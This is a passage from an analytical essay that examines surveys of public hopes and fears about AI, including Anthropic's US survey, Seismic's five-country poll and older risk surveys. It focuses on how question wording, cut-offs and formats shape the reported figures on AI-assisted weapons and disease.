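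Because the cut-off for counting someone as worried is low, the published figure also doesn't show how strong the worry is. If 40% of people worried about terrorism, 25% might have given it a 2, 10% a 3 and only 5% a 4 or 5, or most of the 40% might have given it a 5. The published figure would be the same in both cases, though the difference would matter a great deal to a government planning its defences against an attack.

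The percentages also don't show how many people both hope for cures and fear terrorism. Those two shares add up to less than 100%, so the overlap could be zero. The shares for cures and job loss add up to 112% (48 + 64), so at least 12% of respondents put cures among their top three hopes and also worried about losing jobs to AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on AI-conducted interviews with Claude users in 159 countries, reports that hope and alarm tended to coexist within each person. That is plausible for the general public too, but people who chose to use Claude are a poor sample of it.

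Neither figure measures how likely people think these outcomes are. Ruth thinks a cure and an AI-assisted epidemic are both unlikely, but she would probably count towards both figures. Someone who thinks a terrorist attack with AI is nearly certain but has no strong feelings about it would count towards neither.

### What a margin of ±0.6 points means

Anthropic reports a national margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points, about 1.4 times the ±0.43 expected from a simple random sample of the same size. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 1.95, so the 51,993 interviews were about as precise as a simple random sample of 27,000. Because Anthropic rounded the margin, the equivalent sample size could be anywhere from about 23,000 to 32,000. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.68 for its spring round, so Anthropic's survey probably lost somewhat more of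 its precision.

Much of the loss comes from the state samples. California has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming, but its target sample was only twice as large. If both samples had met their targets, each Californian would have needed more than 30 times the weight of each person from Wyoming in the national figures. The state samples let Anthropic report results for individual states, which an ordinary national poll can't do because it would include only three or four people from Wyoming. Even so, the margin of error for Wyoming is ±9.1 points. The simple formula gives only ±6.4 points for Alaska, which had the fewest interviews, so the weights within Wyoming must also be very uneven.

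Neither ±0.6 nor ±0.43 covers bias in who joins the panel, and Anthropic did not weight by how much people use AI. In its survey, 54% of those who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of non-users. If the panel had ten points too many daily users and ten points too few non-users, the figure for job loss would be 1.6 points too low, a tenth of the gap between the two groups. That error is well outside the published margin, and more interviews from the same panel wouldn't correct it. A survey with that bias and Anthropic's margin would typically miss the true figure by about as much as a simple random sample of 940 people.

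The same imbalance would probably lower the figure for terrorism, since people who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried about every harm on the list. The survey also covered only people with internet access, although its weights match it to all US residents. The size of these errors is unknown. They hardly matter for a result like the 12-point lead of curing disease over helping people with disabilities, since no plausible bias in the panel would reverse it, but the 48% figure could be off by more than a point.

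### Anthropic's interest in the results

Anthropic sells AI, and public hostility could drive away customers and bring stricter laws. The company has since moved to sell shares to the public and, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, began presenting the offering to investors on 10 November 2026. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* cites a CNBC report that the prospectus would name public antipathy as a key risk. A survey in which the most popular hope is a cure for cancer helps a company in this position.

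Public fear of AI could also help Anthropic. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) mentions an ongoing argument that AI leaders stoke fears of rogue AI to get the regulation that suits them best, and notes that Amodei himself has said AI companies lack incentives to be honest about the risks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic presents its share offering as a step towards reducing AI's dangers, and that its filing discusses the possibility of people using AI models to build deadly weapons. Anthropic promotes itself as the careful company and might like to find that the public is terrified of AI, but fewer than half of the respondents in its own survey worried about terrorism, and rogue AI came last. A majority supported more than a minimal government role in only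 two of eight areas of AI policy, privacy and child safety, so support for such a role in national security was below half.

Anthropic was fairly open about its method. It used an outside pollster and disclosed the dates, the panel, the weighting variables and the cut-off for worry. The question formats don't obviously favour the company, because the low cut-off makes fears look more common and the limit of three picks makes each hope look less common. Anthropic also published some unflattering findings. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology's development and use, the lowest share for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put holding AI companies legally liable for harm among their top three answers.

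These findings are good evidence that Anthropic didn't suppress results that reflect badly on its industry, but weaker evidence that it had no interest in the outcome. The 15% applies to AI companies in general, and distrust of the industry may not hurt a firm that claims to be safer than its rivals. Support for regulation also fits Anthropic's plan for mandatory safety testing and government power to block dangerous AI systems, which the announcement goes on to promote.

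The company's interest is easier to see in its summary of the results, which concludes that Americans "are eager to realize AI's promised benefits", than in the numbers. A question about people's top three hopes can't show eagerness, because someone who wishes AI had never been invented could still pick three things they would like it to do. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, all of which found more Americans with a negative view of AI than a positive one. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), a July statement that cites the survey, Anthropic acknowledges that many people worry about AI's capabilities falling "into the wrong hands" and wonder whether the benefits outweigh the costs. None of the questions in the results published in June asked people to weigh the benefits against the costs. The June announcement also leaves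 out the questionnaire, so readers can't check how Anthropic described terrorism to respondents.

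## A survey in five countries where people expected AI to help most with biosecurity

Anthropic asked about hopes and fears on separate lists. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation instead asked people in five countries whether AI would make specific problems better or worse, so respondents had to weigh help against harm. Respondents expected AI to help most with biosecurity and pandemic prevention, although specialists often name biology as a route to catastrophic misuse.

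### What Seismic asked

More than 10,000 people took part in the survey, according to the press release for Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives samples of about 2,000 each for the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Unless the pollster adjusts for population, a figure for all five countries counts Poland as much as the United States, which has about nine times as many people.

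Seismic is a non-profit that uses media and data to raise awareness of AI and "create urgency". Alarming results serve that aim, and its press release stresses that people think AI will make almost everything they care about worse. The optimistic result on biosecurity doesn't support that message, so Seismic had little reason to produce it.

Futurion, a Swedish think tank on working life, repeated the survey in Sweden in March 2026, and its report shows how the questions work. In Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI expected to worsen almost everything"), respondents first rated how big a problem each of 19 issues is today. They then said how they expected AI to change 18 of them (all except AI itself) in five years. Futurion reports the answers as

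net score = share expecting AI to make it better − share expecting AI to make it worse.

Publics with very different views can have the same score. The score is +20 if 45% expect an improvement and 25% a deterioration, or if 21% expect an improvement, 1% a deterioration and everyone else no change. Like Annenberg's question on medical research, the score doesn't measure how large a change people expect.

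In the five countries, expectations were negative for most areas. Mark van Rijmenam's *60% Fear AI Love More Than Mass Unemployment*, a newsletter item about the survey, gives 20% for unemployment, 19% for misinformation and 15% for war and terrorism. Van Rijmenam describes these as the shares who expect each problem to get worse, but they look more like net scores of −20, −19 and −15, since Futurion later reported about −30 for unemployment in Sweden and found Swedes more pessimistic. He also writes that healthcare was the only area with positive expectations, which conflicts with biosecurity's first place unless he counted biosecurity as part of healthcare.

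### The surprise on the Effective Altruism Forum

In *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, found it "pretty surprising" that the public expected AI to have a strongly positive net effect on biosecurity over five years. Respondents with high incomes were even more positive, which the user thought counterintuitive if educated high earners have heard more of the arguments about AI and biological risk. A few weeks earlier, the journal *Science* had published an article on AI tools that could help create viruses that evade current screening. The user concluded that such warnings had made almost no impression on the public.

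The only commenter on the post suggested that "biosecurity and pandemic prevention" combines two very different things, the new dangers that worry specialists and help with "the next covid-19", and that most people were probably thinking of the second. As evidence, the commenter noted that respondents expected AI to improve healthcare to a similar extent, and that they rated biosecurity a smaller problem today than anything else on the list except AI.

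That low rating may reflect the time since the last pandemic. Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats* (2025), which covered 25 countries, found that concern about infectious diseases had declined. But people can take a danger seriously even if they think it is remote today. In a British survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 37% named pandemics among their top concerns and 42% named nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, well ahead of AI.

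### Sweden and other countries

Futurion surveyed 2,013 Swedes online between 12 and 20 March 2026, using a firm that draws respondents from several panels. They were less hopeful than the respondents in Seismic's five-country survey. Only 25% said AI made them hopeful about humanity's future, and 39% said it did not. Both figures were 31% in Seismic's survey.

Biosecurity doesn't stand out in the Swedish results. According to Futurion's summary, healthcare is the only area where Swedes see more opportunities than risks, though a later page calls it one of a few. If the summary is right, the net score for biosecurity was zero or below. The wording may be part of the reason, because the Swedish item, "protection against biological threats and pandemics", mentioned threats. But the country and year also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

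Other surveys have found enthusiasm for AI in medicine. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports an August 2025 survey in nine countries, including all of Seismic's five except Poland. People rated AI's effect so far in 17 areas. The net score for healthcare and medicine was between +21 and +50 in every country, while the score for peace and security was negative in all nine. These ratings cover past effects rather than expectations, but they suggest that people's answers depend heavily on whether a question makes them think of medicine or security, and "biosecurity and pandemic prevention" involves both. Biały and colleagues found a similar pattern across the studies they reviewed, with more support for AI in medical diagnosis and more scepticism about its use in security and surveillance.

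People who expect AI to benefit medicine may still not want it in charge. *Svenska folket och AI* (2025), another Swedish survey, found that most people favoured some use of AI in healthcare and schools but were more resistant to it in their own treatment. Futurion asked whether people would have an operation recommended only by an AI diagnosis, or go to a hospital where AI decides who gets life-saving treatment first. No more than 11% said yes to either question.

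General attitudes to AI differ fairly widely between countries. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France and Poland gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Seismic's five-country average therefore probably combines two fairly hostile publics with three less decided ones. Language doesn't fully explain the divide, since Futurion found Sweden more pessimistic than an average that includes the Americans and the British.

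People in many of these places worry about misuse. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes an international poll in which misuse by bad actors was among the most common fears, along with lost jobs and loss of human control. Like Quinnipiac's question about harm by humans, the phrase "bad actors" could refer to fraudsters or terrorists.

### Have people heard of the danger?

If respondents knew that AI could help with vaccines but had never heard that it could help with biological weapons, they would understandably expect it to improve biosecurity. Even most of the specialists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* had not expected AI to match top virologists at troubleshooting experiments before 2030, though an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025, two months before Seismic's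 fieldwork.

The Swedish survey makes complete indifference unlikely. Futurion asked about 18 risks from AI, including new chemical or biological weapons and new viruses and pandemics, and a majority were moderately or extremely worried about all but two. Unless those two were the weapons and pandemic items, most Swedes were worried about at least one of these items. Neither was in the top five, which ranged from 72% for scam bots to 68% for AI making political decisions, so no more than 68% were worried about each.

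But someone who had never thought about AI and viruses could learn of the connection from the list of risks and then tick "moderately worried". The answers therefore show that Swedes find the danger troubling once a pollster mentions it, but not whether any of them had it in mind when they judged AI's effect on biosecurity.

A message test by Trippenbach and colleagues has the same limitation, because it measured which messages would move people to act rather than how likely they think an attack is. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, one of which was weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. People found messages about jobs and children most compelling and those about human extinction least compelling. Messages about weapons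 came in between, with what Trippenbach and colleagues call "modest engagement".

### Could they know of both and expect a net benefit?

A well-informed person can reasonably expect AI to make pandemics less deadly overall. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, reports from a workshop on biological threats that AI can help detect an attack, trace its source and quickly develop treatments.

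Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a natural pandemic in the next few years is 10%, the chance of a deliberate one is 1%, and either would kill a million people. Expected deaths are then 110,000. If AI triples the chance of a deliberate pandemic to 3% but halves the deaths in any pandemic by speeding up vaccines, expected deaths fall to 65,000 (13% of 500,000). Better medicine outweighs the extra attacks in this example because natural pandemics are so much more common.

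The conclusion depends on how many people a deliberate pandemic would kill. If an engineered virus would kill ten million people rather than one million, the expected deaths before AI are 100,000 from natural pandemics and 100,000 from deliberate ones. With AI, they are 50,000 and 150,000, so the total stays at 200,000 and AI no longer reduces expected deaths. Specialists often worry about engineered viruses because they might be far worse than natural ones.

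Probably few respondents did a calculation like this while working through 18 areas in an online survey. Respondents might still have reached the same view just by thinking that there are many more doctors than terrorists.

### Is the answer in the label?

The words "prevention" and "protection", like "medical advances" in Quinnipiac's older question, name good things. A respondent asked how AI will affect pandemic prevention may consider only whether AI will help the people working to prevent pandemics, which it obviously will. Ruth could say that AI will improve protection because it will speed up vaccines, and still dread an epidemic that someone might start with its help. Her answer would count as optimism about biosecurity even if she thought the danger was growing faster than the protection. The similar score for healthcare also fits this explanation.

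A pleasant label isn't enough to produce a positive score, though. "Elections and trust in democracy" was also on the Swedish list, and Swedes expected AI to damage it. Cybersecurity is a particularly close parallel to biosecurity because AI helps both attackers and defenders, and Swedish women expected AI to make it worse. But most people have heard of hacked accounts and faked videos of politicians, while an AI-assisted epidemic has no familiar example. The most likely explanation for Seismic's result is therefore that the label brought medicine to mind and few respondents had a vivid picture of misuse to weigh against it.

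### What the income result adds

The Forum user who was puzzled by high earners' answers assumed that income is a good proxy for having heard the warnings. If it is, and if the warnings make people less hopeful, high earners should have been less positive about biosecurity than others. They were more positive, which is some evidence against ignorance alone explaining the optimism. It fits better with people weighing both sides and expecting a net benefit.

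But Trippenbach and colleagues report that high earners in the five countries are more positive about AI in general. The Swedish figures show how widespread the pattern is by comparing people with household incomes of up to 200,000 kronor a year before tax to those with more than 700,000.

| AI's expected effect on | Low income | High income | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment | about −30 | about −30 | about 0 |
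| Inequality | −13 | −3 | 10 |
| The economy | −13 | +2 | 15 |
| People's mental health | −16 | 0 | 16 |
| Privacy and surveillance | −22 | −3 | 19 |
| The world | −17 | +9 | 26 |
| Respondents' own children | −11 | +17 | 28 |

High earners in Sweden gave biosecurity +19 and healthcare +22. Given gaps like those in the table, their optimism about biosecurity doesn't need an explanation specific to biology. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that wealthier people trust institutions more because the system appears to work for them, and that they see AI as part of that system. Someone who trusts hospitals and governments to use AI well would expect it to help in a pandemic, even if they had never read about engineered viruses. Age could also explain some of the gap, since many people in the lowest income band may be students.

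### A question that could decide

To separate the explanations, a pollster could first ask people whether they had heard that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. The pollster could then give a random half Seismic's wording and the other half a question that names both sides, such as "In the next five years, will AI do more to help people cause deadly epidemics or more to help people stop them, or about the same?"

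| If people are positive because | Those who had heard, with Seismic's wording | Effect of naming both sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They don't know of the danger | Less positive than the rest | Lowers optimism mainly among those who hadn't heard |
| They expect a net benefit | About as positive as the rest | Changes little |
| The label sounds good | About as positive as the rest | Lowers optimism in both groups |

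People who had heard of the danger might also differ from the rest in income or in how much they use AI, so the pollster would have to compare people who are alike in both. The random split avoids that problem when comparing the wordings, because chance decides who gets which question. The new question would still need a separate "neither" option, so that people who expect AI to make no real difference don't have to give the same answer as those who expect it to help both sides a great deal.

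## How question format changes the answer in three surveys

Surveys from 2018, 2024 and 2025 used different question formats, in which respondents picked a range of probabilities, wrote down whatever came to mind or reacted to items on a list. Their figures on weapons, disease and AI ranged from 9% to 83%, mainly because the formats measure different things.

### Probability bands for 15 global risks

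In January 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI published a survey of 2,000 US adults. The results predate ChatGPT by almost four years and are too old to describe current opinion, but they show how people respond when asked to roughly estimate the chance of large dangers. According to the centre's *Topline questionnaire*, each respondent considered five risks drawn at random from a list of 15. The centre defined a global risk as something that could have a significant negative impact on at least one in ten people worldwide. Respondents chose one of seven probability bands for each risk occurring within ten years, and the centre used the midpoints of the bands to calculate an average.

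The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each band for three of the risks. The averages in the last two rows come from the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results*.

| Answer | Counted as | Weapons of mass destruction | Harmful consequences of AI | Harmful consequences of synthetic biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very unlikely (under 5%) | 2.5% | 7 | 11 | 10 |
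| Unlikely (5–20%) | 12.5% | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Somewhat unlikely (20–40%) | 30% | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Equally likely as unlikely (40–60%) | 50% | 24 | 19 | 23 |
| Somewhat likely (60–80%) | 70% | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| Likely (80–95%) | 87.5% | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Very likely (over 95%) | 97.5% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| I don't know | | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Mean likelihood | | 49% | 45% | 45% |
| Mean impact (0 to 4) | | 3.04 | 2.29 | 2.33 |

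Respondents rated a risk's impact on several countries or industries as minimal (0), minor (1), moderate (2), severe (3) or catastrophic (4). Weapons of mass destruction had the highest average of all 15 risks, and 38% of respondents called their impact catastrophic, compared with 15% for AI. The average treats the step from minimal to minor as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic, though the second could mean millions more deaths. Some people seem to have ignored the definition of a global risk, because 22% called the impact of AI's harmful consequences minimal or minor.

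The published averages match the answers only if each "I don't know" counts as roughly the average answer for all 15 risks, about 56% for likelihood. Among people who chose a band, the averages were 48% for weapons and 44% for AI. The margin of error on that gap is about ±3.5 points even before allowing for weighting, so the survey is only weak evidence that Americans thought the use of such weapons was more likely than widespread harm from AI.

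The averages are also hard to believe as forecasts. The 15 mean likelihoods add up to 8.4, so the average respondent implicitly expected about eight of these global events within ten years. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* warns against taking the likelihoods literally. It suggests that respondents may think the world is in a worse state than it is, may have taken "significant negative impact" to mean something fairly mild, or may have tended to choose answers near the middle of the scale. The middle band was the most popular answer for eight of the 15 risks, including the three in the table.

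Some of the descriptions were also easy to meet. "Conflict between major countries" included economic disputes, and the United States and China were already in a trade war in 2018. A pandemic and a global recession, two more of the 15 events, followed in 2020. Expecting eight of these events was therefore more reasonable than it sounds, but it does not show that Americans thought a nuclear or biological attack was about 50% likely.

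Using midpoints also adds uncertainty. The average for AI would be 36% if everyone had meant the lower edge of the band they chose, and 52% if everyone had meant the upper edge. The lowest band is especially crude for catastrophes. Ruth's estimate of a 3% chance of an AI-assisted epidemic would count as 2.5%, and so would someone else's estimate of one in a million.

### Why these ratings don't measure AI-assisted weapons

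The weapons item covered the use of weapons of mass destruction by anyone and any means. In 2018 a respondent might well have thought of a nuclear war with North Korea. The AI item covered "intended or unintended consequences" that cause widespread harm to people, the economy and the environment, so it combined misuse with loss of control, accidents and perhaps mass unemployment. Neither item required respondents to consider whether AI would help someone make a weapon.

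Multiplying the two averages gives 22%, which is at best the chance that both events happen in the same decade, assuming that neither affects the other. It doesn't estimate the chance of an AI-assisted attack. A large enough attack with an AI-assisted weapon would count as both events, so a consistent respondent can't think it likelier than either of them. The two ratings put no other limit on it. Someone could be certain that a nuclear war and an AI-driven economic collapse are both coming and still think that AI will never help anyone build a weapon. With five items drawn from 15, only about one respondent in ten would have rated both.

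Later in the survey, the centre asked how likely each of 13 specific problems with AI was to affect large numbers of people around the world. The averages ran from 58% to 71%, with autonomous weapons at 62% and AI-assisted cyber attacks at 69%. All 13 were well above the 45% for harmful consequences of AI in general. A problem can affect many people without harming a tenth of humanity, which explains some of the difference. But people also tend to give higher probabilities to what they can easily imagine, and a specific harm is easier to imagine than "harmful consequences". A question about AI and biological weapons might therefore have produced a figure above 45%, even though such weapons are only one way AI could cause harm.

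### Percentages and odds

Asking for odds instead of percentages can change the answers far more than that. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as the one in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. In a discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the post that introduced the institute's report, an employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team.

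The examples may have pulled the second answer down as well as helping people think about small numbers, so that answer isn't necessarily the true one. One example was the chance that a random newborn becomes US president, which is one in ten million. On a scale from 0 to 100, 2% already feels very low, but the same probability sounds alarmingly high when written as "one in 50". Most of these people probably had no particular number in mind and wanted to say that extinction was very unlikely, so they chose a number that sounded small in the format they were given.

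Another post from the institute, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes how people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but overestimate it when asked to think about it. A pollster who asks about an AI-assisted epidemic may therefore create some of the concern that the poll reports.

Asking people to choose from bands instead of typing a number may also raise their estimates, although the evidence is poor. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median member of an audience at Harvard chose the 40–60% band for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI researchers who typed their own numbers in 2023 gave a median of 5%. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the question differed slightly, and more than two years of progress in AI separated the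 surveys, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from the bands.

### Answers in people's own words

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list to choose from. The respondents came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and the researchers weighted the sample by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 election.

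The researchers drew up categories based on a pilot study, earlier research and the answers themselves. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, assign each answer to a category and rate how well it fitted. The model then checked each assignment separately, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. In the weighted results, only 9% named AI. Climate change came first with 58%, compared with 42% for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

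Catastrophic misuse of AI doesn't clearly belong to any one of these categories. Bioterrorism was counted under man-made pandemics, a category separate from other pandemics, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. An answer like "a virus designed with AI" could reasonably have been counted under man-made pandemics or AI, and someone who wrote "biological weapons" may have had AI in mind without mentioning it. The 9% therefore doesn't measure how many people think AI could help someone cause a catastrophe, and most of those people may have been thinking of machines that turn on humans.

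The categories also affect the figures for familiar dangers. A respondent who wrote "nuclear war" counted towards the 42%, but one who wrote "world war" went into a separate category for war and mass violence, even if they were picturing nuclear missiles. When the researchers combined the two categories, the share rose to 75%.

Extinction is also much more extreme than mass death, so someone who expects an AI-assisted epidemic to kill ten million people has no reason to list it as a likely cause of extinction. The limit of three answers also made people less likely to list AI, as it did for each hope in Anthropic's survey.

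### What happens when the pollster names the danger

Rethink Priorities compared its results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which British adults could choose up to three causes of extinction from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Chosen from YouGov's list, 2023 | Written in for Rethink Priorities, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
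| AI | 17% | 9% |

The share of people who named AI was almost twice as high when it appeared on a list, even though people chose only about two causes from the list on average and almost everyone in the open survey wrote three. AI made up roughly 8% of all choices from the list but only 3% of the written answers. The surveys were a year apart, but AI was nearly as prominent in the news in 2024 as in 2023, so the list is the more likely explanation.

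Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. Its earlier US poll, from April 2023, provides a little evidence of embarrassment. The poll estimated that 9% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, while respondents' median guess at that share was 13%. People who hide an embarrassing opinion may still report it as other people's, so the higher guess could mean that some respondents were holding back. But people may also overestimate how worried others are, and a four-point difference is too small to explain why so many more people chose AI when it was listed, so not thinking of AI is probably the bigger factor.

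Questions that explicitly describe AI-assisted weapons produce much higher figures. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British government survey from October 2023 in which 68% of US adults and 67% of UK adults were fairly or very worried about AI-enabled biological weapons. In another 2023 poll, for the AI Policy Institute, a US advocacy group, 75% of registered voters were very or extremely concerned about someone using AI to create a biological weapon. But in another British government survey that year, where people could choose up to three of nine risks, only 23% picked AI's use for cybercrime and terrorism.

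These results are compatible, because naming a danger can itself prompt worry about it, as it may have done in Sweden. Dreksler and colleagues also cite an October 2023 survey of 400 US voters that came closer to measuring likelihood. On average, the voters thought there was a better than even chance that terrorists would use AI weapons in the next decade or two. This is one of the few published estimates of how likely the public thinks something close to catastrophic misuse is, but the sample was small, and answers near 50% often mean that people aren't sure.

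Demand Progress also named weapons in September 2025, when it asked 2,000 US adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years. Its examples were developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons "or blackmailing users". Sixty-three per cent said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. People who think AI could be used for blackmail or fake videos but not for making weapons should also have said yes, because the question wasn't limited to its examples. If respondents were consistent, and those who were unsure about the whole question were also unsure about weapons, then at most 63% think AI could help make such weapons. Like Quinnipiac's question about human survival, this one asked only what "could" happen, so the share who think AI probably will help make them could be much lower.

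### Reasons for and against building advanced AI

The Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 US adults, from 29 September to 5 October 2025, asked about benefits and risks in the same format. The polling firm described "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks, including original scientific research and the treatment of medical conditions, and "superhuman AI" as systems that would greatly exceed the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Respondents then judged whether each benefit was a good or bad reason to develop such systems, and whether each risk was a good or bad reason not to. The table gives the items closest to science, medicine and weapons, and two broader risks, from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

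| Item | Kind of AI | Called it a good reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curing diseases | Expert-level | 83% to develop |
| Education and healthcare regardless of location or income | Expert-level | 75% to develop |
| Solving all major scientific challenges | Superhuman | 67% to develop |
| Ending disease, aging, and death | Superhuman | 58% to develop |
| Military surveillance and automated weapons | Expert-level | 61% not to develop |
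| AI systems becoming impossible to control | Superhuman | 66% not to develop |
| Potential extinction of humanity | Superhuman | 66% not to develop |

Since 83% of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI and 61% called military uses a good reason not to, at least 44% must have said both (83 + 61 − 100).

People can call an outcome a good reason to build or not build AI without expecting it to happen. Someone who thinks AI will never cure anything can still agree that a cure would be an excellent reason to build it. The same is true of extinction as a reason not to build it. In March 2025, 37% of US adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race, far fewer than the 66% who called potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

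None of the items isolated catastrophic misuse. "Military surveillance and automated weapons" concerns what armed forces do with AI, and it combines spying with killing. Many people would also see a stronger military as a benefit, whereas few people object to curing diseases. So the 22-point gap between this item and the one on curing diseases can't show that Americans care more about cures than about preventing catastrophic misuse.

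A few words may matter a lot in the medical items. Support was 25 points lower for "ending disease, aging, and death" than for "curing diseases". Some people may dislike the idea of ending death, which would change society far more than a cure for cancer. Others may have rejected anything that required superhuman AI. The institute changed the benefit and the kind of AI together, so its results can't separate these explanations.

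The descriptions may also have influenced the answers. Both were fairly balanced, mentioning arguments for and against development. But respondents heard that superhuman AI would bring "enormous" benefits or "extreme" risks, compared with "many" benefits and "significant" risks for expert-level AI. They also had to imagine systems that don't yet exist in the form described. An earlier pair of polls suggests descriptions can make a large difference. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of US adults expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, without that description, Rethink Priorities put the share at 48%. Rethink Priorities also offered more answer choices, so the comparison is imperfect, but opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three months.

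### Surveys by campaigners

The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group and benefits from evidence that the public wants strict rules. Its influence is clearest in how it presents the results. Its paper *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) opens with three highlights, all about discontent, caution or regulation, although the 83% for curing diseases was higher than the figure for any risk. It concludes that the public's preferences are a "clear mandate" for policymakers.

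The institute states in its highlights that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That 5% chose developing the technology as quickly as possible. In its slides, Bryson Gillette also counts people who wanted development to continue through normal business processes, which brings the total to 17% for expert-level AI. Normal business processes are arguably closer to the status quo than development at top speed, so the highlight makes the current approach look less popular than it is. The institute also describes YouGov's 37% on extinction as a "similar" finding to its own, though the two figures are almost 30 points apart and measure different things.

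The institute published the results that suit its opponents and called for more studies by independent researchers. Its interest in the subject is a reason to read the questions and the full percentages rather than the summary, but not to dismiss the survey. The same applies to Demand Progress, whose question about weapons and blackmail favours a yes more strongly than anything in the institute's list.

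Even a pollster with no cause to promote can word a question in a way that slightly favors one answer. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a proposed pause in some AI research, and between 58% and 61% supported it, depending on the version of the question. Rethink Priorities used a more neutral wording, which said that "some" technology leaders backed the pause and that others did not, and found 51% support. The gap is small compared with the differences produced by lists and by odds. It may also be due more to the samples than to the wording, since one of YouGov's versions included an argument against the pause and still found 60% support.

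### What "likely" means

The Future of Life Institute reports that two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies develop it without proper safeguards. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and the institute counted 61 or higher as likely. About half of all respondents chose a number above 80, so most of that two-thirds were well above the cut-off.

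However, the question concerned a world without proper safeguards. Someone might think significant harm is 80% likely without safeguards and 4% likely with them, and put the chance of a world without safeguards at 25%. The overall chance of significant harm would be 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%. This person would count among the two-thirds while thinking that significant harm probably won't happen. About half of respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards, so many of them may have thought significant harm likely overall, but the published figures don't show how many.

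The cut-off for "likely" also matters. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's survey, "likely" meant 80% to 95%, while 60% to 80% was only "somewhat likely". Applying both standards to the centre's own data gives very different results:

| Share of respondents who chose | Weapons of mass destruction | Harmful consequences of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% or higher | 33% | 28% |
| 80% or higher | 16% | 16% |

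More people thought the use of weapons likely than widespread harm from AI under the looser standard, but the two were level under the stricter one. From the same answers, a pollster could honestly report that 28% or 16% of Americans thought harm from AI likely, depending on the standard.

The centre and the institute used numbers, but many pollsters offer only words, and people disagree widely about what the words mean. When psychologists ask people to put a number on "possible", for example, the middle half of the answers can span more than 40 percentage points. Two people who both say an AI-assisted attack is "somewhat likely" may have probabilities in mind that are further apart than those of two people who choose different answers.

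The word "concerned" is even vaguer. In spring 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities thought that people could have been judging the probability, the size of the disaster or their own anxiety, so it asked separately how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. Although this question covered far more than extinction, 72% said they worried only a little or not at all. A high level of concern in a poll therefore doesn't mean that people worry much day to day.

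### The next ten years or the next hundred

The probability of a disaster should rise with the time span. If the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is a constant 5% per decade, the chance over 50 years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. On the same assumption, the Centre for the Governance of AI's 49% for weapons of mass destruction would become 97% over 50 years, which is another reason to doubt that people meant the 49% literally.

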